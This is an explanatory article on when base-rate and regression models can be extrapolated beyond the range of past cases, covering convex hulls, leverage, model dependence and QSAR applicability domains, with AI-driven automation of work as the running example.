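# Extrapolating base-rate models to cases outside the range of historical data

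## Base rates, models of past cases and the case without precedent

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among a set of past cases. If 30 of the last 100 bridges that a railway built ran over budget, the base rate of overruns is 30 per cent, and the simplest forecast is a 30 per cent chance that the next bridge will too. The 100 bridges are the reference class (some authors say "comparison class"), the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the base rate. A base-rate model is any rule that turns past cases into a probability for a new one, from a plain count to a formula with many inputs. Insurance premiums and medical risk scores are based on such models. All such models need the new case, called the target case, to have something in common with the old ones. Their value is much less clear when the target is larger, faster or broader in its effects than anything in the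 record, and advanced AI has become the usual example.

### Why forecasters start from the record

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, asked entrants in a forecasting tournament whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One entrant reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, and only this remark gives a forecaster past events to count. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, use the two remarks to distinguish the inside view, which works from the details of the case, from the outside view, which places the case among others like it.

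In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had made much the same distinction between what one knows about a particular novel (its author, style and plot) and what one knows about how novels sell. They argued that people rely on the details of the case even when those details are scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 7 per cent chance, at least one is slightly more likely than not to happen. A planner who imagines each step in turn tends to miss this combined risk, which is already reflected in the completion times of past buildings.

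Kahneman and Tversky's remedy starts from the average for the reference class and adjusts it for the details of the case only as far as those details predict the outcome. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while the average book of its type sells 4,000. The editor believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky use that figure to calculate a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They then add 0.6 of the gap between the average and the editor's estimate to the average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

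An expert may object that this procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond all those on record. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few such exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, which usually does more harm than good. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of broadly similar manuscripts, but it is less reassuring when the target is known to be exceptional before the forecast. They also concede that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record, and give as examples the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. Changing the units sometimes helps. Development costs for unlike products are hard to compare, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget may be easier to compare.

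Forecasting tournaments have since given the advice some empirical support. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned entrants to a training course of under an hour or to no training. The trained group's error scores were 10 to 12 per cent lower in the first two years and 6 to 7 per cent lower in the last two. Of the ten principles in the later version of the course, the use of comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy, though the forecasters reported for themselves which principles they had used. Karvetski and colleagues avoided relying on self-reports by training a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in one tournament and 0.32 in another. These correlations are modest, and they may arise because good forecasters do many things well. The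 questions ran for weeks or months, rarely much more than a year, and most concerned politics, so the evidence comes from cases where precedents are fairly easy to find.

Builders of AI forecasters also start from base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasting agents, includes an instruction to estimate the base rate before considering specifics, so that a vivid story does not dominate the forecast. But "base rate" is now used more loosely. Some of the bot builders in *Programming Prescience* (2026) anchored on prediction-market prices, which are other people's judgements rather than counts of past cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim sounds weird, and guessed that only a fifth of uses involve a reference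 class. Kokotajlo worried that the good record of actual counting gives these other methods undeserved credibility.

### From one class to a model

A base rate is easy to count once someone has picked the class, but every case belongs to many classes, and different classes can give different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A commission later concluded that there were no such weapons. At the time, 8 of 194 countries (4 per cent) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Adding chemical and biological weapons changes the outcome being counted and raises the figure to 26 of 194, or 13 per cent. Counting only Middle Eastern countries changes the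 class and gives 3 of 18, or 17 per cent. Any of these figures is far enough from certainty that it should have made analysts hesitate, but in other cases the choice of class can matter more.

A broad class has many members, but they may be too varied for the forecaster to learn much about the target. A narrow class fits the target better but has fewer cases, and the target may fall outside their range even in an ordinary business like publishing. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that an author's few earlier books seem like the natural comparison for a new one, but that the new book could well sell more or fewer copies than any of them.

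Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on two choices, a description of the case and a rule that turns the description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87 per cent, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. They could have reached a different number if they had used other categories. On this account, a base rate is the output of a look-up table, which is about the simplest rule possible.

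A look-up table that sorts cases by five attributes with four levels each has 1,024 classes, and most records are far too short to fill them. Instead of sorting cases into classes, a model can compare them by their features, which are measured attributes such as a patient's age or a technology's cost. Regression fits one formula to all the past cases, so an estimate for 52-year-olds draws on data about people aged 48 and 60. Similarity methods don't fit a formula but give each past case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the target case, and the forecast is the weighted average of the past outcomes.

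A model with features still depends on the forecaster's judgement, but makes it explicit. Starting from the rate of similar events is sound advice, but the forum post *Multitudinous outside views* points out that it leaves open which events are similar and how to define similarity. The forecaster settles this by choosing which attributes to include in the model and how much each counts.

### Why advanced AI is the standard hard case

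People who think AI has no proper precedent usually point to its speed, its breadth and its possible effect on its own development. The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from SCSP, a US think tank concerned with technology and national security, describes AI as spreading across the United States twice as fast as the internet did.

The argument from breadth is that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that 250 years ago 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms, and that displaced workers moved into factories and later into offices. He bets "pretty strongly" against this happening again, because AI may cover most human cognitive abilities and so also be good at the jobs displaced workers would move into. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the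 extreme case, an economy in which computing power could do all economically valuable work.

AI may also speed up the research that improves it. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. It then asked how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would more than triple, so that one year brought more improvement than three years at the earlier pace. Earlier technologies had weaker versions of this feedback loop. For example, people use machine tools to make machine tools and computers to help design chips.

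If the historical record includes mechanised agriculture, it already contains a case in which most people's work nearly disappeared, over two centuries. AI may therefore have a precedent for the share of jobs it displaces, but perhaps not for the number displaced per decade or the range of abilities a machine can replace. Many people reason from older cases. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a "patient" camp that looks at motor engines and the internet and expects AI to take several decades to work through the economy. Writers disagree about which reference class AI belongs to, and some deny that events so novel can have useful probabilities.

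### An invented record

A small invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. Of ten past technologies, the first automated 1 per cent of paid work hours, the second 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent. A lasting fall in employment followed four of them. This record is gloomier than history as Amodei tells it, in which workers have always eventually recovered from such shocks.

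| Share of paid hours automated (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting fall in employment | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The single feature is the share of hours automated. Real models use a similar feature. Anthropic, for example, has published economic scenarios to 2030, without assigning them probabilities, in which AI can automate or augment a growing fraction of the tasks workers perform.

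The base rate over the whole record is 4 in 10, or 40 per cent. A forecaster who prefers a narrower class, the technologies above 5 per cent, finds 3 falls in 5 cases, or 60 per cent. A regression uses the feature directly. Count a fall as 1 and no fall as 0, and draw the straight line that minimises the squared errors. It passes through the average case (5.5 per cent of hours, a probability of 0.40) and rises by 8/82.5, or about 0.097, for each further percentage point of hours:

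probability of a fall ≈ 0.40 + 0.097 × (share of hours − 5.5)

For a new technology that automates 8 per cent of hours, the line gives a probability of about 64 per cent. A similarity method that averages the three nearest past cases (7, 8 and 9 per cent) gives 2 in 3, or 67 per cent. These two different methods agree closely here because there are past cases on both sides of the target. The line is still a crude way to estimate probabilities, since it falls slightly below zero at 1 per cent of hours.

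If the target automates 30 per cent of paid hours, its share is three times the largest on record. It is 20 percentage points above the nearest past case, while the whole record spans only 9 points.

### Three questions that people run together

One can tell whether the target is outside the data by comparing its features with those of the past cases, without knowing whether employment fell after any of them. This looks trivial with one feature, but with several, "outside" needs a definition. The farming example suggests that the answer can change with the features one chooses.

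How a given method behaves outside the range of the data can be worked out mathematically, without any opinion about AI or labour markets. Anyone can put 30 into the straight line, or into the average of near neighbours, and calculate the result. Different methods may give very different results.

There is reason to believe the result only if whatever linked automation to employment in the ten old cases still operates at 30 per cent. The formula produces a number for 30 per cent just as it does for 8, so getting a number is not evidence that the link still holds.

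People arguing about AI often move from a description of the target, or the result of a calculation, to a conclusion about what to believe without justifying the step. Someone who says "AI is unprecedented, so history is no guide" has not examined any method of using history. Someone who says "The base rate is 40 per cent, so the risk is 40 per cent" has given no reason to trust theLLM-free calculation behind the number. Kokotajlo opens with an exchange about an "AGI takeoff", a rapid climb by AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One person argues that because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, we have only outside-view considerations to go on. Kokotajlo replies that this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. Both accept that a takeoff would be new, but they disagree about what its novelty implies for belief.

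Whether to believe a probability is also harder to judge when it concerns a single event. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 60 of 100 events that a forecaster puts at 60 per cent should happen. Höltgen points out that calibration is a property of sets of predictions, and that it is too much to expect for a handful of very grave decisions. On Höltgen's account, a good past record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction, even if only a small one.

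## What it means for a case to lie outside the data

With one feature, a case lies outside the data if its value is below the smallest or above the largest past value. In the invented record, a value of 8 per cent of hours is inside the data and 30 per cent is outside. A second feature makes this harder to judge, because a target can have an ordinary value on each feature but a combination of values unlike any on record.

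### Ordinary features in a new combination

Suppose the forecaster also records how long each technology took to spread. The first automated 1 per cent of hours in about one decade, the second 2 per cent in about two, and so on up to 10 per cent in about ten. With decades on the horizontal axis and the percentage of hours on the vertical axis, the past cases lie near the straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 10). The target is a technology expected to automate 9 per cent of hours in two decades, which puts it at (2, 9). The past cases include a technology that spread in about two decades and one that automated about 9 per cent of hours, but none that did both.

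The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the past cases. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, suggest picturing the cases as nails in a cork board and the hull as a rubber band stretched around them. Here the hull is a thin sliver along the diagonal, and (2, 9) is well outside it. Statisticians usually call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation.

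A target is inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the past cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For every past technology, the number of decades it took and the number of percentage points it automated were roughly equal. The same is true of any weighted average of them, so no average comes near (2, 9).

Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it has a precedent, because they record different variables. Someone who recorded only the share of hours would find the target well inside the data. If they recorded percentage points per decade instead, every past technology would score about 1 and the target would score 4.5, and they would call it unprecedented without needing a convex hull.

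### Leverage and the confidence interval

The hull only sorts cases into inside and outside. Leverage, a quantity from linear regression, measures how far a case is from the centre of the data relative to their spread. With one feature the formula is

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx

where n is the number of past cases, x is the value for the case in question and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the past cases from their mean. In the invented record n is 10, the mean is 5.5 and Sxx is 82.5. A technology at 10 per cent of hours has a leverage of 0.1 + 20.25/82.5, or 0.35. At 30 per cent the leverage is 0.1 + 600.25/82.5, or 7.38.

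No case in the sample can have a leverage above 1. For a past case, leverage is how far the fitted line would move at that point if the case's outcome changed by one unit, and the line never moves further than the outcome does. A leverage of 7.38 is therefore far beyond that of any past case. Some cut-off rules for rejecting a prediction are based on this limit. With several features, leverage also depends on how they vary together, so the target at (2, 9) would have high leverage even though neither coordinate is unusual on its own.

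The confidence interval around a regression line widens with the square root of leverage. At 30 per cent of hours it is about 4.6 times as wide as at 10 per cent, so it reflects some of the added uncertainty in distant predictions. But the extra width reflects only uncertainty about the line's intercept and slope. The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear and stays linear as far as the target.

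In the invented record, the line gives a "probability" at 30 per cent of hours of 0.40 + 0.097 × 24.5, or about 278 per cent. With only ten cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −5 to 560 per cent, which includes every possible probability. If the forecaster finds 990 more technologies with exactly the same pattern, so that there are 100 at each share of hours, leverage at 30 per cent drops to 0.07, although the target is no nearer to any past case. The interval shrinks to about 256 to 299 per cent, which makes the forecast much more precise but no less absurd, since the interval now excludes every possible probability.

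Most cases are less obvious. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, imagine using US data to estimate how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and then by 200. Any analyst would refuse to make the second estimate, yet the same formula produces both. King and Zeng ask where between the two the analyst should stop, and point out that the standard output of a regression can't settle this because all of it assumes the model is right.

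### How far apart two good models can be

The political scientists King and Zeng wanted a check that did not assume any particular model. They call an unobserved case a counterfactual, whether it is a forecast or a "what if" question about the past. They want to know its model dependence, which is how much the prediction changes between models that fit the past about equally well.

Their proof takes two such models and a point at the centre of the data (or of a large cluster of past cases near the target) where the two give about the same prediction. It assumes that each model has a limit to its steepness, so that the first model's prediction changes by at most L1 for each unit of distance and the second's by at most L2. Between the centre and the target, the first prediction can move by at most L1 times the distance and the second by at most L2 times the distance. The predictions started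 together, so they end up furthest apart if one climbs as fast as it can while the other falls as fast as it can:

disagreement at the target ≤ (L1 + L2) × distance from the centre

King and Zeng conclude that the further a case is from the data, the more a prediction about it can depend on the choice of model. Their argument applies to any outcome and to nearly all the models social scientists use.

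The result is a loose upper limit on disagreement. Suppose that two models of the invented record can each rise or fall by at most 0.097 per percentage point of hours, the steepness of the fitted line. At 30 per cent of hours, 24.5 points from the centre, the limit is 0.194 × 24.5, or 4.75. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit rules nothing out once it passes 1, at about 10.7 per cent of hours, barely past the edge of the record. The limit also does not measure error, because two models can agree perfectly at 30 per cent and both be wrong, for instance if both leave out the same cause.

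The steepness limits also have to hold over the whole range between the data and the target, including where there are no observations. This excludes models with a sudden jump. If employment stayed stable until machines did a quarter of all work and then collapsed, the right model would be a step function, and the theorem would not apply. King and Zeng call their assumption weak because most published models satisfy it. This describes the models fairly, but it isn't evidence that the world changes smoothly outside the range of the data.

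Since the limit grows with distance, King and Zeng offer two ways to judge it without using the outcomes. One is the hull test. Statisticians had long discussed the hull but seldom used it with more than a couple of features, because the number of faces grows so quickly that a computer can't list them all. King and Zeng's algorithm checks whether some weighted average of the past cases equals the target, without building the hull. This is a standard linear programming problem that a computer solves in seconds even with many features.

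The other is a version of the Gower distance, which is the difference between two cases on each feature, divided by that feature's range in the data and averaged over all features. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ by an average of 30 per cent of each feature's range. The target at (2, 9) is about 0.39 from the nearest past cases, and the technology at 30 per cent of hours, described by that feature alone, is 20/9, or about 2.2, from the nearest past case. A target with a distance above 1 from even one past case must be outside the hull, but a target can also be outside with no distance above 1, as (2, 9) is. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a past case as nearby if it is closer to the target than roughly the average distance between pairs of past cases.

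They tried both checks on a large data set about countries and their governments. The hypothetical case of Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 is outside the hull, because no autocracy on record resembled Canada in its other measured features, while the case of Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 is inside. When they switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, only 28.4 per cent of the 5,814 resulting cases were inside the hull. Political scientists had studied the effects of democracy for half a century, and much of that work had extrapolated without anyone pointing it out.

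### The dispute over peacekeeping

In their 2007 paper, King and Zeng reanalysed a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. Doyle and Sambanis had found that the odds of a successful peace were 23 times as high where the United Nations ran a multidimensional operation, with tasks such as rebuilding the economy and overseeing elections. There were only seven such operations. To estimate their effect, the model has to predict what would have happened in each war if the UN had made the opposite choice.

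None of those counterfactuals was inside the hull, and on average only 1.3 per cent of the wars were near them. One reason is that all seven operations followed wars in which the parties had signed a treaty, while only about a fifth of the other wars had one. The record contains no UN operation of this kind after a war without a treaty, so any estimate for such a case has to come from the model.

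King and Zeng then added a single term to the original model, which let the effect of an operation depend on how long the war had lasted. For the wars as they actually happened, the two versions gave nearly the same predictions in all but six cases. For the counterfactuals, their predictions were almost unrelated. UN operations helped most after short wars in the original model, but in the modified one they made hardly any difference after short wars and helped most after wars of about ten years. King and Zeng did not prefer either version, and neither the data nor the theory in the original study gave grounds for choosing between them. This is much stronger evidence than the theorem because it provides two actual models whose predictions conflict on a question of policy.

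Schrodt (2007), in *Of dinosaurs and barbecue sauce*, objected that statisticians already had a "perfectly good measure" of the problem in the variance of a regression's prediction error. King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), answered that this variance is valid only if the regression model is exactly right, which is what is in doubt. They are right about the variance as a measure of uncertainty, as the interval around 278 per cent shows. But a weaker form of Schrodt's point holds. The variance grows with leverage, which depends only on the features and so can measure distance even for someone who doubts the fitted line.

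Schrodt also noted that a target just outside the hull may be closer to most of the data than one in an empty space inside it, and that a few odd cases can stretch the hull. King and Zeng had already mentioned the first problem, which they consider rare, and had offered the Gower distance as a safeguard. On the second, they assume that the analyst has already removed outliers, an assumption that is less satisfying when precedents are scarce. Adding one technology that automated 40 per cent of hours to the invented record makes the target at 30 per cent an interpolation. It also reduces the Gower distance from the target to its old nearest neighbour from 2.2 to 0.5, because the range of the data grows from 9 points to 39. Historical evidence, rather than either test, must determine whether this eleventh technology is an outlier to discard or the only relevant precedent.

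Sambanis and Doyle (2007) defended their work in *No Easy Choices* by arguing that with 122 wars (the number in the final model) and 11 features, no counterfactual could fall inside the hull, so failing the test meant nothing. King and Zeng refuted this claim as stated by constructing a data set of the same size in which every counterfactual is inside, but its ten control features are exact copies of one another, so it has only two distinct features. Their better evidence is a random sample of 122 people from an experiment on attitudes to trade, where 78.7 per cent of the counterfactuals were inside the hull, so a small data set does not have to fail the test.

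In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, Sambanis and Michaelides (2008) used simulated data to show that the tests indicate extrapolation more often when there are fewer cases per feature, even when there is no risk of bias by the paper's standard. They concluded that the tests are too severe for many data sets in political science.

The two sides disagree about whether "the data" means the observed sample or the population behind it. Sambanis and Michaelides count a case as inside if that population could have produced it. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply with the example of a feature whose observed values are 0, 1 and 3. If the analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, which allows every whole number from zero up, then 200 counts as inside. Under a normal distribution, no value is ever outside. They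 also reran the simulation and found that with fewer cases or more features, the nearest comparable case does get further away. Dividing each of ten features into ten bands gives ten billion combinations, and a thousand cases leave nearly all of them empty. King and Zeng accept that the population definition can be reasonable for someone who knows the population and the shape of the relationship, and who is sure that the relationship still holds at the target. A forecaster facing a new technology meets none of these conditions, so King and Zeng's definition is safer in that situation.

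### When nearly every case is outside

Sambanis and Michaelides were nevertheless right that the hull test becomes hard to pass as the number of features grows. If ten past cases and a new one come from the same source, the chance that the new case is neither the smallest nor the largest of the eleven on a given feature is 9/11, or 82 per cent. With ten unrelated features, the chance that it is within all ten ranges is (9/11)^10, about 13 per cent, and the hull is smaller than the box that those ranges form. Most new cases would therefore fail the test even though they come from the same source as the past ones.

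In machine learning, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than 100 features, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of any data set of realistic size. They relied on a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. For new cases to fall inside the hull, the number of past cases must grow roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of features. For 100 features, that is about 11 trillion cases.

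The pattern is much the same for real images. Balestriero and colleagues checked how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections, of handwritten digits, small pictures and photographs. They used a network that summarises each image in 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, at least 90 per cent of the test images in each collection were inside. With 30 numbers, the shares were 14 per cent for the digits, 1 per cent for the photographs and about zero for the small pictures. The chance of landing inside can fall even when data vary in only a few underlying ways, as images may. In simulated data that followed a single curve, it still fell as the curve wound through more dimensions.

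By then, image classifiers were already very accurate on tests made up almost entirely of cases outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will predict badly, and hoped for definitions of extrapolation that track performance better. The hull is therefore of little use as a warning in models with many features, where almost every new case falls outside it.

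Success with dog photographs does not show that models can predict well for every case outside the hull. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were new only in the sense that the eleventh case above is new. A technology that automates three times as many hours as any before it is outside the hull for a different reason, and success with the photographs is no evidence about it. Base-rate models of rare historical events usually have only a handful of features, because there are too few cases to support more, and with so few features the hull can still separate Poland from Canada.

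In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) try to predict the effects of combinations from records in which only one feature at a time was ever active, such as trials of single drugs. If past doses of two drugs ran from 0 to 10, one drug at a time, the convex hull of the data is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Giving both drugs at a dose of 8 is outside it. Šola and colleagues draw the boundary as the box formed by the range of each feature, which contains (8, 8), and prove that under certain conditions the single-drug data determine the outcomes everywhere in the box.

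The conditions are demanding. The outcome must be the sum of a separate effect for each drug and one or more interaction curves, each of which depends on a weighted total of the doses. Random variation between patients must enter before the interaction curve acts, as if some patients had received slightly more or less than the recorded dose, and the outcome must either only rise or only fall as that variation increases. The variation then moves some patients further along the curve than their recorded dose would, so the spread of outcomes at the recorded doses gives information about doses that no one took. Šola and colleagues report good predictions for unseen combinations in simulated and real data, although their neural network does not enforce all the conditions of the proof.

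In the invented record, the box of ranges is the square from 1 to 10 on each side, and (2, 9) is inside it. The proof would not cover that target, because the past technologies varied in both features at once. But the example shows that a new combination of familiar values may be predictable if one knows enough about how the features combine. A technology at 30 per cent of hours is outside both the box and the hull.

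## Deciding when a model should not be used

Toxicologists have long needed a rule for when to discard a prediction. Regulators cannot test all of the tens of thousands of chemicals they must assess, so they sometimes accept estimates from models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Chemists call these models quantitative structure-activity relationships, or QSARs. They are base-rate models in which the past cases are tested chemicals and the features are properties such as molecular weight.

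A model's applicability domain is the region of feature space in which people judge its predictions reliable. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model for regulatory use should come with a "defined domain of applicability". Modellers often leave it out. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of harm to the thyroid hormone system, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37 per cent.

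The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) uses alcohols to illustrate a model's domain. Suppose chemists know the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, which rise in a straight line with molecular weight. Pentanol is between butanol and hexanol, so they can estimate its effect from the line. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain, although they belong to the same family.

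Chemists have seen such trends fail. The toxicity of aldehydes tracks their tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water, but only in molecules with up to ten carbon atoms. Longer molecules act on the body by a different mechanism, so the relationship no longer holds. The data on the shorter molecules don't show where the change will come. A forecaster who extends the hypothetical record from 10 to 30 per cent of paid hours runs the same risk.

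The domain also depends on the outcome being predicted. Phenols and anilines are different classes of chemical, but both have a narcotic effect on aquatic animals, so one model of that effect can cover both. A model of genetic mutations can't group them together, because aromatic amines, which include anilines, often cause mutations and phenols do not. King and Zeng's distance checks ignore the outcome, so they cannot detect such differences.

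### The main tests

*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, includes 11 tests of whether a new molecule is inside the domain. The simplest checks whether each feature falls within its past range. In the invented record, it accepts any technology between 1 and 10 per cent of hours. With several features, the ranges form a box that ignores how the features vary together, so the odd technology at two decades and 9 per cent of hours passes. Aligning the box with the data's main directions of variation solves that problem, as does using the convex hull. Both methods still accept cases that fall in empty space in the middle of the data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of past cases arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty centre.

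For regression models, chemists usually compare the leverage of the new case with a "warning leverage" of 3p/n, where p is the number of features plus one and n is the number of past cases. This cut-off is three times the average leverage of the past cases. With one feature and ten technologies, it is 3 × 2/10, or 0.6. The target at 30 per cent of hours has a leverage of 7.38, more than 12 times the cut-off, and any technology above about 11.9 per cent also exceeds it.

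The cut-off also remains useful when a larger record makes the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. When the record grew to 1,000 technologies with the same pattern, the interval shrank and leverage at 30 per cent dropped to 0.07. But the cut-off also drops, to 0.006, so the target's leverage is still about 12 times the cut-off. The test remains in use. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a paper on a group of industrial chemicals, combines it with feature ranges.

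Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, but a target far from the centre can still be close to a cluster of past cases, so other tests use the distance to the nearest cases. In the invented record, the most isolated past technology, at 10 per cent of hours, is on average 2 points from its three nearest neighbours. The target is on average 21 points from its three nearest. If the forecaster takes the 2-point distance as the limit, the domain ends at 11 per cent. Other limits are possible. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, found no strict rules for setting such thresholds and had to try several.

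A density estimate reflects both how many past cases are near the target and how close they are. Schultz and colleagues put a small bump over each past case, add the bumps together and read off the height at the target. If each bump in the invented record reaches 2 points to either side, the density falls to zero at 12 per cent of hours and stays there. In Schultz and colleagues' tests on materials data, low density generally went with larger errors and unreliable estimates of uncertainty. Because "inside the domain" has no single definition, they checked their method against four, including ones based on chemical similarity and the size of the prediction error.

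### Maps of where a model applies

Ecologists may measure soil or wildlife at a few hundred sites and then use climate data to map predicted values for a whole continent, including mountains and deserts where nobody took a sample. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposed marking the "area of applicability" on such maps, where the model's average error should match the error found in cross-validation. In cross-validation, the modeller repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts the part set aside.

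Meyer and Pebesma's method first puts all features on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the fitted model, so that irrelevant features hardly count. It then divides the distance from the new location to the nearest sample by the average distance between samples to get a dissimilarity index. To find the cut-off, they calculate the same index for every sample, measuring to the nearest sample outside its cross-validation group, and take the value that 95 per cent of the samples do not exceed. They use this cut-off because cross-validation measured the error only at distances like these, so the error further out is unknown.

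In the invented record, the average distance between two technologies is 3.67 points, so the target's index is 20/3.67, or 5.5. When the forecaster sets aside each technology in turn, it is 1 point from its nearest neighbour, so its index is 1/3.67, or 0.27. That value becomes the cut-off, and the domain it defines also ends at 11 per cent of hours.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. In one example with 50 sample sites and a variable that ran from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. These results strongly support the method, but they had made the variable depend entirely on climate, so unfamiliar climates were almost the only source of error. They expect a weaker link between unfamiliarity and error where the features predict the outcome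 less well, as is surely the case for employment.

A location can also be close to one sample and far from all the others. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the samples within the cut-off distance. In their simulations, this count predicted local error better than distance to the nearest sample, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.74 against 0.57 for randomly placed samples and 0.71 against 0.40 for clustered ones. On their map of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon resemble only a very few sampled sites. A forecaster whose only close precedent for AI is the mechanisation of farming is in a similar position.

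### How well the tests pick out bad predictions

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared tests of whether a model's prediction can be trusted, using five public data sets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. For each test, they ranked the held-out cases from most to least trustworthy and accepted them in that order until the average error passed a set limit. A good test ranks the bad predictions last, so more cases can be accepted before the error reaches the limit.

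| Test | Cases accepted, average of five data sets (%) | Lowest and highest result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among copies of the model | 62 | 48 and 75 |
| Leverage | 48 | 27 and 68 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest case | 46 | 30 and 72 |
| Angle between the case and its neighbours | 23 | 5 and 62 |

The winning test trains many copies of the same model on random resamples of the data and measures how far their predictions differ. Meyer and Pebesma got the opposite result when they tried a version of it on their map of Europe. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the differences among the trees' predictions did not match the pattern of the true errors. A decision tree gives every case beyond the edge of the data the same prediction as a case at the edge, so if the trees' predictions are close for a technology at 10 per cent of hours, they will be just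 as close for one at 30 or 90.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of cases. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) point out that a prediction can be doubtful either because the new case is unlike past ones or because similar past cases had different outcomes. In the invented record, the prediction for a technology at 6 per cent of hours is doubtful for the second reason, since employment fell after some similar technologies but not after others. Khurshid and colleagues split their data at random, so most of their test cases resembled the training cases, and many of the errors probably arose because similar cases had different outcomes. Their ranking is a good guide for ordinary cases but weak evidence about which test to trust for a technology far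 outside the record.

### What the tests miss

A test for whether a case is outside a model's domain can't use a feature that nobody recorded. The OECD guidance warns that a chemical with low leverage may still be outside the domain because it contains a toxicophore (a group of atoms that causes a particular kind of harm) that none of the training chemicals had.

Suppose a new technology automates 8 per cent of hours. It has a leverage of 0.18, exactly matches the share of a past technology, and passes the range, leverage, distance and density tests. The regression line gives a 64 per cent chance of a lasting fall in employment. But suppose workers displaced by each of the ten past technologies could look for jobs that the machines were unable to do, and the new technology can do most of those jobs too. Amodei worries that AI differs from past technologies in this way. The 64 per cent estimate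 could then be far too low, and the tests would not detect the problem.

Recording the feature helps only some of the tests. If the forecaster adds the share of alternative jobs that each technology could do, the value is 0 for all ten past cases and perhaps 70 per cent for the new one. The range and hull tests now reject the target. Leverage can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the feature's spread, which is zero. Meyer and Pebesma's method has the same problem when it rescales the features. Its weights would not help either, because they reflect how much each feature contributed to predictions of past outcomes, so a feature that never varied would get a weight of zero.

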